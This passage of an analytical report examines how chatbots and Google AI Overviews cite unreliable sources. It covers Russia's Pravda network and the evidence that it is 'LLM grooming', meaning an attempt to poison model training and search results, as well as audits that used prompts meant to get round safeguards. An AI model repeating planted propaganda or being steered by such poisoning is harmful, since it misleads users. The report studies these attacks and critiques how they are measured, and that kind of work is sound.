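| Score only those that PC1 covers (as published) | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| Give them all Facebook's score (estimate) | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.16 |

On these assumptions, about 60% of the published lead comes from scoring some social platforms as if they were publishers. The remaining 40% or so is still larger than the 0.008 lead on the Lasser list. Either more social links have scores than the estimate assumes, or the Lasser list also lacks some other low-scoring sites. Removing the 11 platforms from the study's data and recalculating the averages would give an exact figure.

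There are reasonable arguments for including them, since people who scroll through the results see the posts, and some are unreliable. In one case that Grossman and colleagues describe, an Overview named Jake Paul as the winner of a boxing match against Anthony Joshua that had not yet taken place. Of the several sources it cited, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account made this claim. But the score of 0.407 applies to all of Facebook, so a football club's announcement on its own page would get the same score as that post, which makes the score almost useless for judging either one.

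Including social platforms makes sense for measuring how much loosely edited material a search page contains. The second study's evidence on this is strong, since Overviews had a smaller share of social links in all 19 categories. But including them obscures whether Google's AI chooses better news outlets than Google's ranking does, and the comparison on the Lasser list suggests hardly any difference between the two.

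Overviews also cite many sites that are not among the top search results. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, Google's documentation describes a technique called query fan-out, in which the system runs several related searches instead of only the one the user typed. This would explain why, in the study by Xu and colleagues, 29.8% of the sites in an average Overview appeared nowhere on the first page of results and only 48.0% were among the first ten links. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) similarly found that less than half of Overview links overlapped with the top ten results.

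Sources from outside the first page had a slightly higher average score than those on it (0.757 compared with 0.724). They were also much less likely to be social platforms (3.4% compared with 18.5%), so this difference in scores, too, may have little to do with publisher quality.

The most likely explanation for the opposite results is that Overviews cite far fewer social media posts than the whole results page contains, but cite publishers of about the same quality as those in the top results. The remaining differences are small enough that the choice of queries, tiers or coverage could reverse them. A researcher could check this by taking the top ten results from both datasets, leaving out social platforms, and applying both lists to both sets of links.

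### Good sources and supported statements

Even if the Overviews had clearly cited better sources, that would not have shown that they were more faithful to those sources. Xu and colleagues checked faithfulness separately, using a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to extract 98,020 statements from 7,491 Overviews and compare them with the text of all the pages each Overview cited. They found 11.0% of the statements unsupported.

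The cited pages clearly supported 84.6% of the statements and supported another 4.4% in vaguer terms. For 7.0%, no cited page mentioned the point. A cited page contradicted the statement in 2.7% of cases, and the pages disagreed with one another in 1.4%. For example, one Overview said the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, although its source said the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit.

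The correlation between an Overview's source quality and its share of supported statements was about 0.045. Squaring that figure shows that source quality accounts for roughly 0.2% of the variation in support. A low correlation is plausible because a model can misread a page or add a detail from elsewhere, regardless of who published the page. The correlation may also be low partly because the cited pages supported every statement in 41.9% of Overviews, leaving no errors to explain in those cases.

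The 11.0% figure is uncertain. The researchers didn't collect the text of social media pages, so a statement that came from a YouTube video would count as unsupported. If every doubtful statement in an Overview with a social media link were supported by that link, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Pages with changing information cause a similar problem. Only 48% of statements in the climate category counted as supported, largely because many of those searches were about the weather and the forecasts had changed by the time the researchers saved the pages.

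The checking seems reasonably accurate. Human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 model verdicts, sampled equally from the five categories. The first step was less complete, as the model missed about 17% of the factual statements in a sample of 100 Overviews. The results also come from only one US location and one 40-day period.

Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements with usable links in their health Overviews (uncertainty range 45% to 69%), compared with 94.8% in the other study's health category. That category had only 74 Overviews, all for trending searches, whereas the HealthBench questions were often long descriptions of someone's symptoms or situation.

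The two groups also measured support differently. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page that the Overview cited. Agnoli and colleagues checked each statement against the pages linked to it, using a stricter program. In a sample of 100 statements, the program rated 54% as supported and human reviewers rated 67% as supported, so the researchers adjusted their overall estimate upwards from 47.1%. They counted factual statements without any link separately, and these made up a further 20.8% of all the text they examined. In one Overview, Google's AI told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, although none of the cited pages gave that advice.

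Their study also tested whether the answers were right. For each question, HealthBench includes a list, written by doctors, of points that a good answer should make or avoid. GPT-4.1 graded the Overviews against these lists. The Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy, losing points mostly for omissions. For 2,065 questions, the doctors had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the Overviews for those questions contained one.

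Neither good sources nor supported statements predicted a good answer. Scores for accuracy and completeness were almost uncorrelated with the two measures of page quality (0.10 and −0.05) and with the share of supported statements (0.01). Overviews with no links did as well as those with links, earning 40.4% of the available points compared with 39.2%. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Google's model may write mostly from what it learned in training, or may write the answer first and then look for pages that match it. In either case, better links would do little to improve the answer.

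## Russian state propaganda and the delay before new sites are rated

A study can count a site as unreliable only if a rater has already assessed it, which helps anyone who can create websites in bulk. The best-documented example is the Pravda network, a large group of sites that republish Russian state claims. Researchers have tested several times how often chatbots repeat or link to its stories.

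### What the network is

The network launched in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, first identified it in February 2024 and traced it to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

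The sites copy material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, and do no reporting of their own. In March 2025 NewsGuard counted 150 domains aimed at 49 countries in dozens of languages. About 40 were Russian-language sites named after places in Ukraine, such as Kherson-News.ru, and about 70 targeted Europe. Most of the rest targeted other parts of the world, and a few had themes, such as NATO.news-pravda.com.

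Other counts from the same weeks differ. *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), describes several hundred sites. The difference may depend on whether subdomains such as Trump.news-pravda.com and NATO.news-pravda.com are counted as separate sites. In a later NewsGuard report, *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem*, Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) put the number of sites at nearly 300 and the network's 2025 output at 6.3 million articles.

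The sites have very few readers. One of the English sites, Pravda-en.com, averaged 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT.

### Why the articles may be meant for AI

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) calls the network "almost certainly intended" to shape the answers of certain language models, a tactic researchers call "LLM grooming". The main evidence is that the network publishes a huge amount but has very few readers. The English site also gives crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, a full directory of its articles. NewsGuard also cites John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a roundtable there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

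This evidence is circumstantial. Ordinary publishers also give crawlers directories, and a network that copies articles automatically can publish millions of them with little effort, whether or not it is trying to influence AI systems. Dougan is best known for a different set of fake news sites.

Propaganda can reach a chatbot's answers when a search engine retrieves an article in response to a user's question, or when a developer includes the article in the text used to train the model. DFRLab looked for evidence of training in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. The archive held 37 pages from the English Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Those pages are still a tiny fraction of the archive, which adds about 2 billion pages a month, and developers filter it before using it.

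The lab also tested whether a model had memorised Russian propaganda. Its researchers gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of a 2023 RT article about American "biolabs" in Ukraine, and the model completed the article almost word for word. In the same test, the model did not reproduce articles from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. The researchers could not properly test Pravda articles, because most of them appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

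Publisher ratings can measure only what a chatbot retrieves and links to. If a model learned a false claim in training, its answer may repeat the claim without linking to any site that spreads it.

### NewsGuard's audit of March 2025

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, on 15 false claims that the network had spread. Analysts put each claim to each chatbot in three ways:

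- an "innocent" prompt asked neutrally whether the claim was true
- a "leading" prompt assumed that it was true and asked for details
- a "malign" prompt tried to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting round its safeguards.

Of the 450 answers, 33.6% repeated the false claim, 18.2% gave no real answer and 48.2% debunked it. When asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots presented the ban as fact. Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, had never been available in Ukraine.

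Of the 450 answers, 56 (12%) linked to a Pravda article with a false claim. Two of the chatbots never give sources, and the share among the other eight was 16%. The percentages imply that 151 answers repeated a claim, so at least 95 of those did not link to the network. The chatbots may have found the claims on other sites, since the network copies its material from elsewhere. The audit therefore shows that chatbots often repeated claims the network had spread, but not that the network was usually the reason.

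The one-third figure also includes answers to the malign prompts, which most people would never write, and answers that repeated a claim "only with a caveat urging caution". NewsGuard published the figure without separate rates for the three kinds of prompt.

### A replication with much lower numbers

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*) tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 in April 2025 with 13 questions, five of them based on NewsGuard's audit. The researchers put each question to four separate copies of each chatbot from Manchester and four from Bern, and collected 416 answers.

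Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to the Pravda network. Whether a link appeared depended heavily on the question:

| Questions | Answers | Answers with a Pravda link |
|---|---|---|
| Three on broad claims that the media had widely debunked | 96 | 0 |
| Five from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Five on very specific claims | 160 | 20 (13%) |

One of the broad questions was whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. A specific one was whether the Pentagon supervises 13 laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia.

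Alyukov and colleagues explain this with "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published very little. Newspapers rarely write about an event that never happened, so a chatbot that searches for one may find only the fabricated story. On this account, the problem is a shortage of good pages, and the network does not need to manipulate anything.

The pattern fits data voids, but it doesn't rule out manipulation. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without targeting them, and its links would appear in the same places. The researchers reply that a campaign to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas the network copies everything. That is evidence against careful targeting, but the network could still be flooding the web with articles deliberately.

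The large gap between 33% and 5% probably has several causes. The researchers used no malign prompts, and they asked for a "yes" or "no" followed by an explanation and sources. "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" is also easier to answer correctly than "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" NewsGuard had publicly debunked its five claims the month before, which made the voids smaller and may have helped too. The 416 answers come from only 13 questions, so a few different questions could have changed the result considerably.

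Later NewsGuard data support the idea that chatbots repeat more falsehoods on topics with little news coverage. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 chatbots on pro-China falsehoods. The chatbots repeated 35% of those about Taiwan, whose local news gets little international coverage, and 20% of those about the West.

### Counting links to state media

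In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit, described earlier, about 18% of the 300 answers contained links to Russian state-attributed sources of any kind, but Maristany de las Casas found only two links to the Pravda network. That number is low largely because most of the questions were about broad subjects, such as the main obstacles to peace, on which there are plenty of other pages to cite.

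| Test | Sources counted | Share of answers that cited them |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Pravda network | 12% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Pravda network | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | All Russian state-attributed sources | 18% |

A wider definition can give a much higher figure. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, found "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of answers about global conflicts. These figures are all based on outlets' ties to a state, so none is a low-credibility rate.

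### Repeating a claim and citing a bad source

NewsGuard's best-known regular test of chatbots, the AI False Claims Monitor, scores their answers rather than their sources. In each edition, analysts put ten false claims from the news to the leading chatbots, using the same three kinds of prompt, and judge whether each answer repeats the claim.

| Edition | Repeated the claim | Gave no answer | Total failures |
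|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 49% |
| June 2025 | – | – | 40% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 35% |
| January 2026 | More than 28% | – | – |

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) emphasises the rise in false answers from 18% to 35%. It attributes the rise to web search, which led chatbots to answer questions they used to decline. But total failures, which include both false answers and non-answers, fell over the same year, and the share of answers that debunked the false claim rose from 51% to 65%. Whether chatbots improved overall depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

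The claims also change from one edition to the next, and there are only ten of them, so a difference between any two editions could easily reflect harder or easier claims. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports that total failures dropped from 40% to 25% in one month and were back at 35% a month later. The January 2026 figure comes from NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots again in May 2026, but its public page gives no overall rate for that edition, and readers must fill in a form to get the report.

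A chatbot that rarely cites low-credibility sources can still repeat false claims often. Perplexity had the lowest low-credibility rate of the four assistants that Vykopal and colleagues tested. But Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Perplexity repeated 47% of the false claims in NewsGuard's test, the second-worst result of ten. The two tests used different claims and prompts, so their results don't contradict each other, but neither result could have been used to predict the other.

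### Citing a source in order to refute it

Chatbots can also link to a propaganda site in a correct answer. When NewsGuard asked whether Trump had ordered the closure of an American military facility in Greece, one chatbot replied that there was no definitive evidence, but included three Pravda articles among its sources.

Alyukov and colleagues read all 34 answers that linked to the Pravda network. Four used the links to support a false claim. About two-thirds of the other 30 warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation, and the rest presented the Pravda articles as one side of "conflicting reports". Only one answer explicitly called the Pravda site a source of disinformation.

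Only 1% of the 416 answers used a Pravda link to back up a falsehood, but all 34 answers with Pravda links would count against the chatbots in a low-credibility rate. The choice of measure also affects which chatbots do badly. Gemini never linked to the network but gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, while Copilot seldom supported the claims but gave 28 of the 34 answers with links.

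Links in answers that debunk a claim are arguably still worth counting, because they send readers to the site, often without a warning, and may help it in other ways. Marc Faddoul, director of the research group AI Forensics, told Marchl and colleagues that articles exposing the network may push its sites up in search results, because search engines treat links as a sign of importance. A researcher can report counts with and without these links by recording, for each link to a low-rated site, whether the answer accepts, doubts or rejects the page's claims.

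### The NPR and NewsGuard test

In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots with ordinary search. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each narrative, one neutral and one that assumed it was true, for a total of 30, and used no malign prompts.

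In mid-July, NewsGuard asked the questions of six chatbots with web access: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. NPR entered them into four search engines: Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex. NPR also collected the AI summaries above the results, except on Yandex, which rarely produced any.

NPR checked whether each AI response began with a correct answer or a direct challenge to the false premise, whether it analysed the claim or its sourcing accurately at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. NPR classed a response that met all three criteria as a debunk, one that met none as a complete failure, and any other as "muddled".

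The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time on average. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots and Google's AI Overview rejected the premise.

Meta AI gave a muddled answer to a question about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Six paragraphs down, it added that it could find no official confirmation.

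NPR compared AI answers with search results by looking only at cases in which nothing challenged the falsehood. A page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the false story uncritically. By this measure, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines, while the AI summaries failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's were in between.

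This standard is easy for search engines to meet, since one good link anywhere on the first page is enough to pass, even if the user never clicks it. That makes the chatbots' lead more convincing. Google's and Bing's summaries are harder to compare, because Google showed one for 27 of the 30 questions and Bing for fewer than half. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links.

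NPR also checked the links against several databases of state-controlled and state-aligned media. AI answers mostly cited these outlets at about the same rate as the search engines listed them. Failure rates differed even though the rates of state media were similar, which suggests that much depends on how a chatbot uses a page after retrieving it.

For at least one chatbot, citing state outlets was associated with repeating their claims. Claude's answers had more state-aligned sources when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. This is weak evidence, because an average failure rate on 30 questions would mean only seven or eight failures. The cause is also unclear, since the sources may have misled Claude, or a lack of good coverage may have led to both the bad links and the wrong answers.

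NewsGuard's own audit of Claude, from late April 2026, doesn't settle this. Marchl and colleagues report that Claude repeated pro-Kremlin claims in 3 of 20 answers to typical users' questions and cited Russian state-affiliated media in all three. They don't say how often it cited such media in the other 17. In one of the three answers, Claude wrongly said that 450 Ukrainians a month were dying while crossing a river to avoid conscription. It cited a Pravda site and an RT article. RT is an unreliable publisher, but its article gave a figure of 45 deaths in total, which was correct at the time.

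### How long a rating takes

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | The network launches |
| 2023 | The English site, news-pravda.com, starts to grow |
| February 2024 | Viginum identifies the network |
| August 2024 | NewsGuard's tests start to document chatbots relying on it |
| March 2025 | NewsGuard's audit gives the network's score as 7.5 out of 100 |
| 7 March 2025 | Date of MBFC's rating |

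Identifying the Pravda network took 22 months from its launch. Media Bias Fact Check's *Pravda Network* rated it almost three years after the launch, and about seven months after NewsGuard first documented that chatbots relied on it. NewsGuard may have rated the network well before its audit. Chatbots may also have cited the network before August 2024, but NewsGuard had begun its regular tests only that July.

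New articles can reach chatbots far more quickly. One answer in the March 2025 audit cited a Pravda article published weeks earlier, on 20 February.

Until a rater adds a site, links to it are unrated and usually don't count toward the score. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 citations to rated sites, with four going to one propaganda site and none to any other unreliable site. Its low-credibility rate is 4%. The propaganda site's owners then move their articles to a new domain, and the chatbot cites the same articles there. Only the other 96 citations are now rated, so the rate falls to zero even though users still get the same propaganda.

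An old list of ratings can miss a network in the same way. PC1's ratings date from before the English Pravda site began to grow, so any links to that site in Yang's data would almost certainly have counted as unrated. Vykopal and colleagues collected their answers after MBFC had rated the network, so they could count such links as low-credibility.

### Rating a whole network at once

Raters can save time by giving one rating to a whole network, as both NewsGuard and MBFC did here. This is reasonable when the sites have the same operator and publish the same material. If NewsGuard counted sites the same way in 2025 and 2026, the network added about 10 sites a month, which is manageable for a company that added about 137 sources a month between 2019 and 2024. Recognising a new network is harder than keeping up with a known one.

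A rating for a whole network is useful in a study only if the researcher's program can match it to every address in the network. A program that strips subdomains will convert Trump.news-pravda.com to news-pravda.com, so a new section of that site gets the rating immediately. Kherson-News.ru belongs to the same network but has a different domain, so it needs its own entry. Media Bias Fact Check says the network has at least 193 websites but lists only one address, news-pravda.com, so someone has to add the others by hand. Searching addresses for the word "pravda" would miss Kherson-News.ru and include Pravda.ru, an unrelated site.

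Specialists can provide fuller lists. DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst run a dashboard that tracks the network in near real time, and NPR's databases included CheckFirst's list of Russia-affiliated sites. Maristany de las Casas recommends that AI companies build a shared, regularly updated list of state-attributed sources. Researchers can also save their links and score them again a year later, when raters have assessed more of the sites.

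None of these lists can identify propaganda on third-party sites. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit, ChatGPT answered questions in three languages using an RT article that an obscure Azerbaijani site had reposted. The institute separately found 919 sites outside the network that had linked to the network's articles between July 2024 and July 2025. If a chatbot cites one of those sites, the link gets that site's rating, if it has one.

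## Partisan sites that look like local news

American political groups also publish partisan websites that look like local newspapers. Critics call these sites "pink slime", after a meat by-product added to some beef. NewsGuard, which planned to monitor 1,162 of them before the 2024 elections, says political organisations on the left and right fund many of them without clearly telling readers. In 2026 its analysts tested how often chatbots cite such sites.

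### Who runs the networks

The best-known network, Metric Media, supports Republicans. The Tow Center (2022), a research institute at Columbia University's journalism school, counted more than 1,200 of its sites. The company says it fills a "growing void in local and community news". According to The New York Sun's *Democrats Fire Up ‘Fake News’ Websites to Sway Battleground State Voters*, its sites championed conservative candidates before the 2020 election. NPR (2022) found that in Illinois, the talk-show host Dan Proft ran both a network of news sites and a political action committee, which raises and spends campaign money. The printed editions that NPR reviewed didn't clearly disclose their agenda.

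Democrats' allies have used the same method. *Just in time for the midterms* (Arvanitis and Sadeghi, 2022) described five state news sites that mixed stories about lakes and museums with material meant to win votes for Democrats. The sites also published in print and bought Facebook ads. The New York Sun reports that the law firm of the Democratic election lawyer Marc Elias incorporated a non-profit called American Independent Media five days before the sites went online. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) counted at least 51 sites in a pro-Democratic network, including the Milwaukee Metro Times.

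Looking like a newspaper can have legal advantages too. Columbia Journalism Review's *Star Spangled Media petitioned lawmakers for press status* (2024) describes a site whose operators sought the news media's exemption from campaign-finance rules. A leak suggested ties to a liberal "dark-money" group, one that doesn't reveal its donors.

Each side in Alaska's 2026 Senate race had its own site. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) cites local reporting that American Independent Media was behind The Alaska Independent, and that One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, was behind The Alaska Navigator. The Juneau Independent, the local outlet that reported this, also told readers that it was not connected to The Alaska Independent.

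### The audit of September 2026

NewsGuard's analysts published their audit in Politico Magazine on 25 September 2026, less than six weeks before the midterm elections. They gave seven chatbots election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. Novaknown reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site, and that only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

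| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 of 24 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 of 24 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 of 24 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 of 24 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 of 24 | 29.2% |
| All | 81 of 168 | 48.2% |

(The counts are worked out from the percentages, on the assumption that each chatbot gave 24 answers.)

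With so few answers, a chatbot's result near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. The gap between ChatGPT and Grok is probably real, but Copilot and Gemini differ by only three answers, so the order in the middle of the table means little.

The choice of prompts matters more for the overall figure. NewsGuard built the test around 12 sites it had picked, so the 48.2% is probably closest to the chance that a chatbot cites such a site when the site has relevant content. Voters also ask when the polls close and how to register, so the share across all their questions could be far lower.

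In 13 of the answers (7.7%), a partisan site was the only source the chatbot named in its text, although other links sometimes followed. These answers are the most worrying because a reader who doesn't open the links sees no other source. In the other 68 answers that cited a partisan site, the site may have supplied anything from the main argument to a candidate's age.

### Left and right

Left-leaning sites appeared in 61 answers (36.3%) and right-leaning sites in 20 (11.9%). These add up to the 81 answers that cited a partisan site, so no answer cited sites from both sides.

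This doesn't show that chatbots prefer Democratic sources. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks published much more often during the period it examined. If they had published three times as many relevant articles, a chatbot that chose articles at random would cite them about three times as often. Dividing each side's citations by its number of relevant articles would help separate political preference from the effect of volume.

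Another test, by the Washington Post, found that chatbots made heavy use of a right-wing site, the Ballot Brief, an election reference that one man built with AI. Werdmuller (2026) quotes the results in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*. ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of answers about the election and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first used voter guides from established non-profits, but frequently linked to the Ballot Brief in the Post's second round of tests.

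ChatGPT had the highest rate in NewsGuard's audit, but in the Post's test its rate was less than a third of Copilot's. Chatbot rankings on this problem therefore depend heavily on which sites the testers look for. Claude's change between rounds suggests that these rankings can also become outdated quickly.

### Why chatbots find these sites

*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes a test NPR ran less than two weeks before the election. NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District cared about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first, with the "Most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site that had published only 16 stories, all about McCann.

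The Beacon is one of 10 sites that each promote a single Democrat in a competitive House race. They belong to a network of 37 sites that the security firm VisionHeight identified. NPR couldn't find out who runs them, and the House Democrats' campaign committee denied involvement. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of those in the test.

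A search engine may select a page like the Beacon's because it directly answers a narrow question about a named candidate and its source code labels it as a news article. A local newspaper may have printed nothing on McCann's plans for the cost of living. That gap would resemble the data voids that Alyukov and colleagues found around obscure Russian claims, except that the missing coverage here concerns real candidates. Good coverage may also exist on sites that chatbots can't use. NewsGuard reported in 2024 that 67% of top news sites had requested that AI chatbots not access them, which could lead the chatbots to use weaker sources.

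The shortage of local news is a plausible explanation, but none of these tests measured it. A researcher could ask the same questions about districts with several working newspapers and districts without one. If the shortage is the main cause, partisan sites should appear much more often in answers about the districts without one.

A company's search and ranking choices evidently matter as well as the shortage, because Huo reports that Google's products avoided promoting the same sites. However, Google's Gemini cited a partisan site in 10 of its 24 answers in NewsGuard's audit.

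### Three meanings of "untrustworthy"

The Beacon may well have described McCann's plan accurately. His campaign website would be an ordinary source for the same plan, and readers would know he was promoting himself. Renée DiResta, a Georgetown University researcher who studies influence campaigns, told NPR that it makes sense for campaigns to optimise their message for chatbots, but that posing as a news outlet is deceptive.

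An answer can be lopsided even when its facts are accurate. "Most detailed" compares McCann with his opponents, and 16 articles about one candidate can't support that comparison. The chatbot may have put him first only because someone had published more about him.

A site can therefore be untrustworthy because it publishes falsehoods, because it hides its owner, or because it campaigns for one side while posing as neutral. These faults often occur together, but a study that counts only one of them can get a very different rate. In this invented example, a chatbot gives 100 answers with one source each:

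| Source | Answers | Publishes falsehoods | Hides owner | Poses as neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary newspaper | 50 | No | No | No |
| Openly partisan magazine that prints false stories | 10 | Yes | No | No |
| Accurate "local" site that names its political owner | 20 | No | No | Yes |
| Accurate "local" site that hides its owner | 15 | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Local" site that hides its owner and prints false stories | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
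| **Share of answers with this fault** | | **15%** | **20%** | **40%** |

The share is 50% if any one of the three faults is enough. NewsGuard's audit is closest to the last column because it counted partisan sites that imitate local news, whether or not the cited article was true.

Ordinary publisher ratings could miss most of this. Suppose a site reports accurately but hides its owner, editors and writers, and presents opinion as news. Under NewsGuard's weights it loses 30 points and scores 70, so a study that divides sites at 60 counts it as reliable. It falls to 52 only if NewsGuard also fails it for irresponsible reporting. In MBFC's factual-reporting formula, the worst possible marks for transparency and one-sidedness add up to 3.5, so they alone can't put a site in the "Mixed" band, which starts at 4.5. If all 12 sites in the audit were of this kind, a study using either list could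 report a low-credibility rate of zero for the same 168 answers.

Combining several faults into one measure makes the result hard to interpret. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which 90% of four chatbots' answers about elections failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection", and nearly 36% contained a factual error. More than half of the answers must therefore have failed only on bias or source selection, which depend more on the assessor's judgement.

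### Telling the reader who is behind a source

The audit also suggests a different measure, which is whether the chatbot tells readers who is behind a source. By this measure, a chatbot may cite a partisan site if it discloses that the site is partisan.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that cite a partisan site | 81 ÷ 168 | 48.2% |
| Answers that cite one without identifying it as partisan | 80 ÷ 168 | 47.6% |
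| Disclosure rate, among answers that cite one | 1 ÷ 81 | 1.2% |

Chatbots seldom describe the publisher in other settings either, as Alyukov and colleagues found with links to the Pravda network.

This measure has an advantage for election questions, where partisan sources are often relevant. A voter may want to know what One Nation says about a Democrat, and a chatbot that avoided every partisan source couldn't answer. The measure also applies to accurate articles, which would pass a test for falsehoods.

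The test needs a clear rule for what counts as disclosure. The name of the site is not enough, because readers can't learn anything about American Independent Media from the name "The Alaska Independent", which is also easy to confuse with the Juneau Independent. "A left-leaning site" is more useful, and "a site that a Democratic-aligned non-profit runs" is better still. For the Kalamazoo Beacon, whose operators NPR couldn't identify, the best available answer is that it covers only one candidate and nobody has established who owns it.

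A developer could raise the disclosure rate by adding a standard warning to every political link, but readers would soon learn to ignore it. Testers would therefore have to include real local newspapers among the cited sites to check for false warnings. Even a correct label doesn't fix a lopsided selection of facts, so testers should also check whether the answer treats the candidates fairly. The disclosure rate also doesn't measure whether voters notice the label. Novaknown points out that NewsGuard measured only citations, not whether voters believed the answers or changed their votes. It also cites a February 2026 Pew survey in which 13% of American adults said they got news from chatbots.

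### What an independent replication would need

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells a browser extension for $4.95 a month that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, and its *Microsoft's Copilot* (2024) promotes the use of those ratings in Copilot, another chatbot it tested. Finding that chatbots almost never label partisan sources helps NewsGuard sell its ratings. That doesn't make the results wrong, and the NPR and Washington Post tests found the same kind of problem with different sites. But NewsGuard chose the sites, wrote the prompts and judged the answers, and Politico didn't replicate the work.

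NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* warns that repeating one of its audits weeks later will probably give different results, because of new reporting and differences in users' subscriptions and locations. It says different results are not evidence that the original audit was flawed. This is reasonable, but it means a failed replication could never count against an audit unless outsiders can inspect the original answers.

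A new test would need a written rule for choosing the sites, applied equally to both parties, and questions that come from voters instead of the sites' own articles. It should record how much each side published and put the same questions to an ordinary search engine, as NPR did for foreign propaganda. Without that comparison, a citation rate can't show whether chatbots expose voters to partisan sites more often than an ordinary search would. Two people who don't know which chatbot wrote an answer should separately judge whether it discloses the source's politics and whether the cited point is true.

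It would also need each chatbot to answer about 384 different questions, 16 times as many as in NewsGuard's audit, for a margin of error of 5 percentage points. Asking the same 24 questions 16 times would measure how much a chatbot's answers vary, but would add little information about other races.

If NewsGuard released its prompts, its list of 12 sites and the 168 saved answers, other researchers could do some of the checking without a new test, by classifying the same citations themselves and seeing whether they also get 81.

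## When the list is built into the system being tested

NewsGuard launched its own chatbot, NewsGuard AI, on 23 June 2026. It answers questions about the news using only sources that the company rates as generally reliable (NewsGuard, 2026). A researcher who checked its citations against NewsGuard's scores would find almost no unreliable sites, because NewsGuard has already excluded them.

### How NewsGuard AI works

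About 12,000 of the more than 36,000 sources NewsGuard has rated qualify for the list. They include newspapers, broadcasters, opinion magazines, newsletters, think tanks, hospital systems, universities and government sites. NewsGuard excludes a source if it promotes provably false claims, if a hostile foreign power operates it, or if it scores below 60. The first rule can make the list stricter than a cut-off of 60 alone, since a site that fails only the criterion on false content still scores 78. But the list also admits sites that score 60 to 74, which NewsGuard classes as "credible with exceptions".

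NewsGuard promises that the chatbot won't draw on fake local news sites that political activists secretly fund. Its three rules don't guarantee this, because an accurate site that hides its owner can still score 70 and break none of them. To keep such sites out, NewsGuard must either mark them down on other criteria too or exclude them separately.

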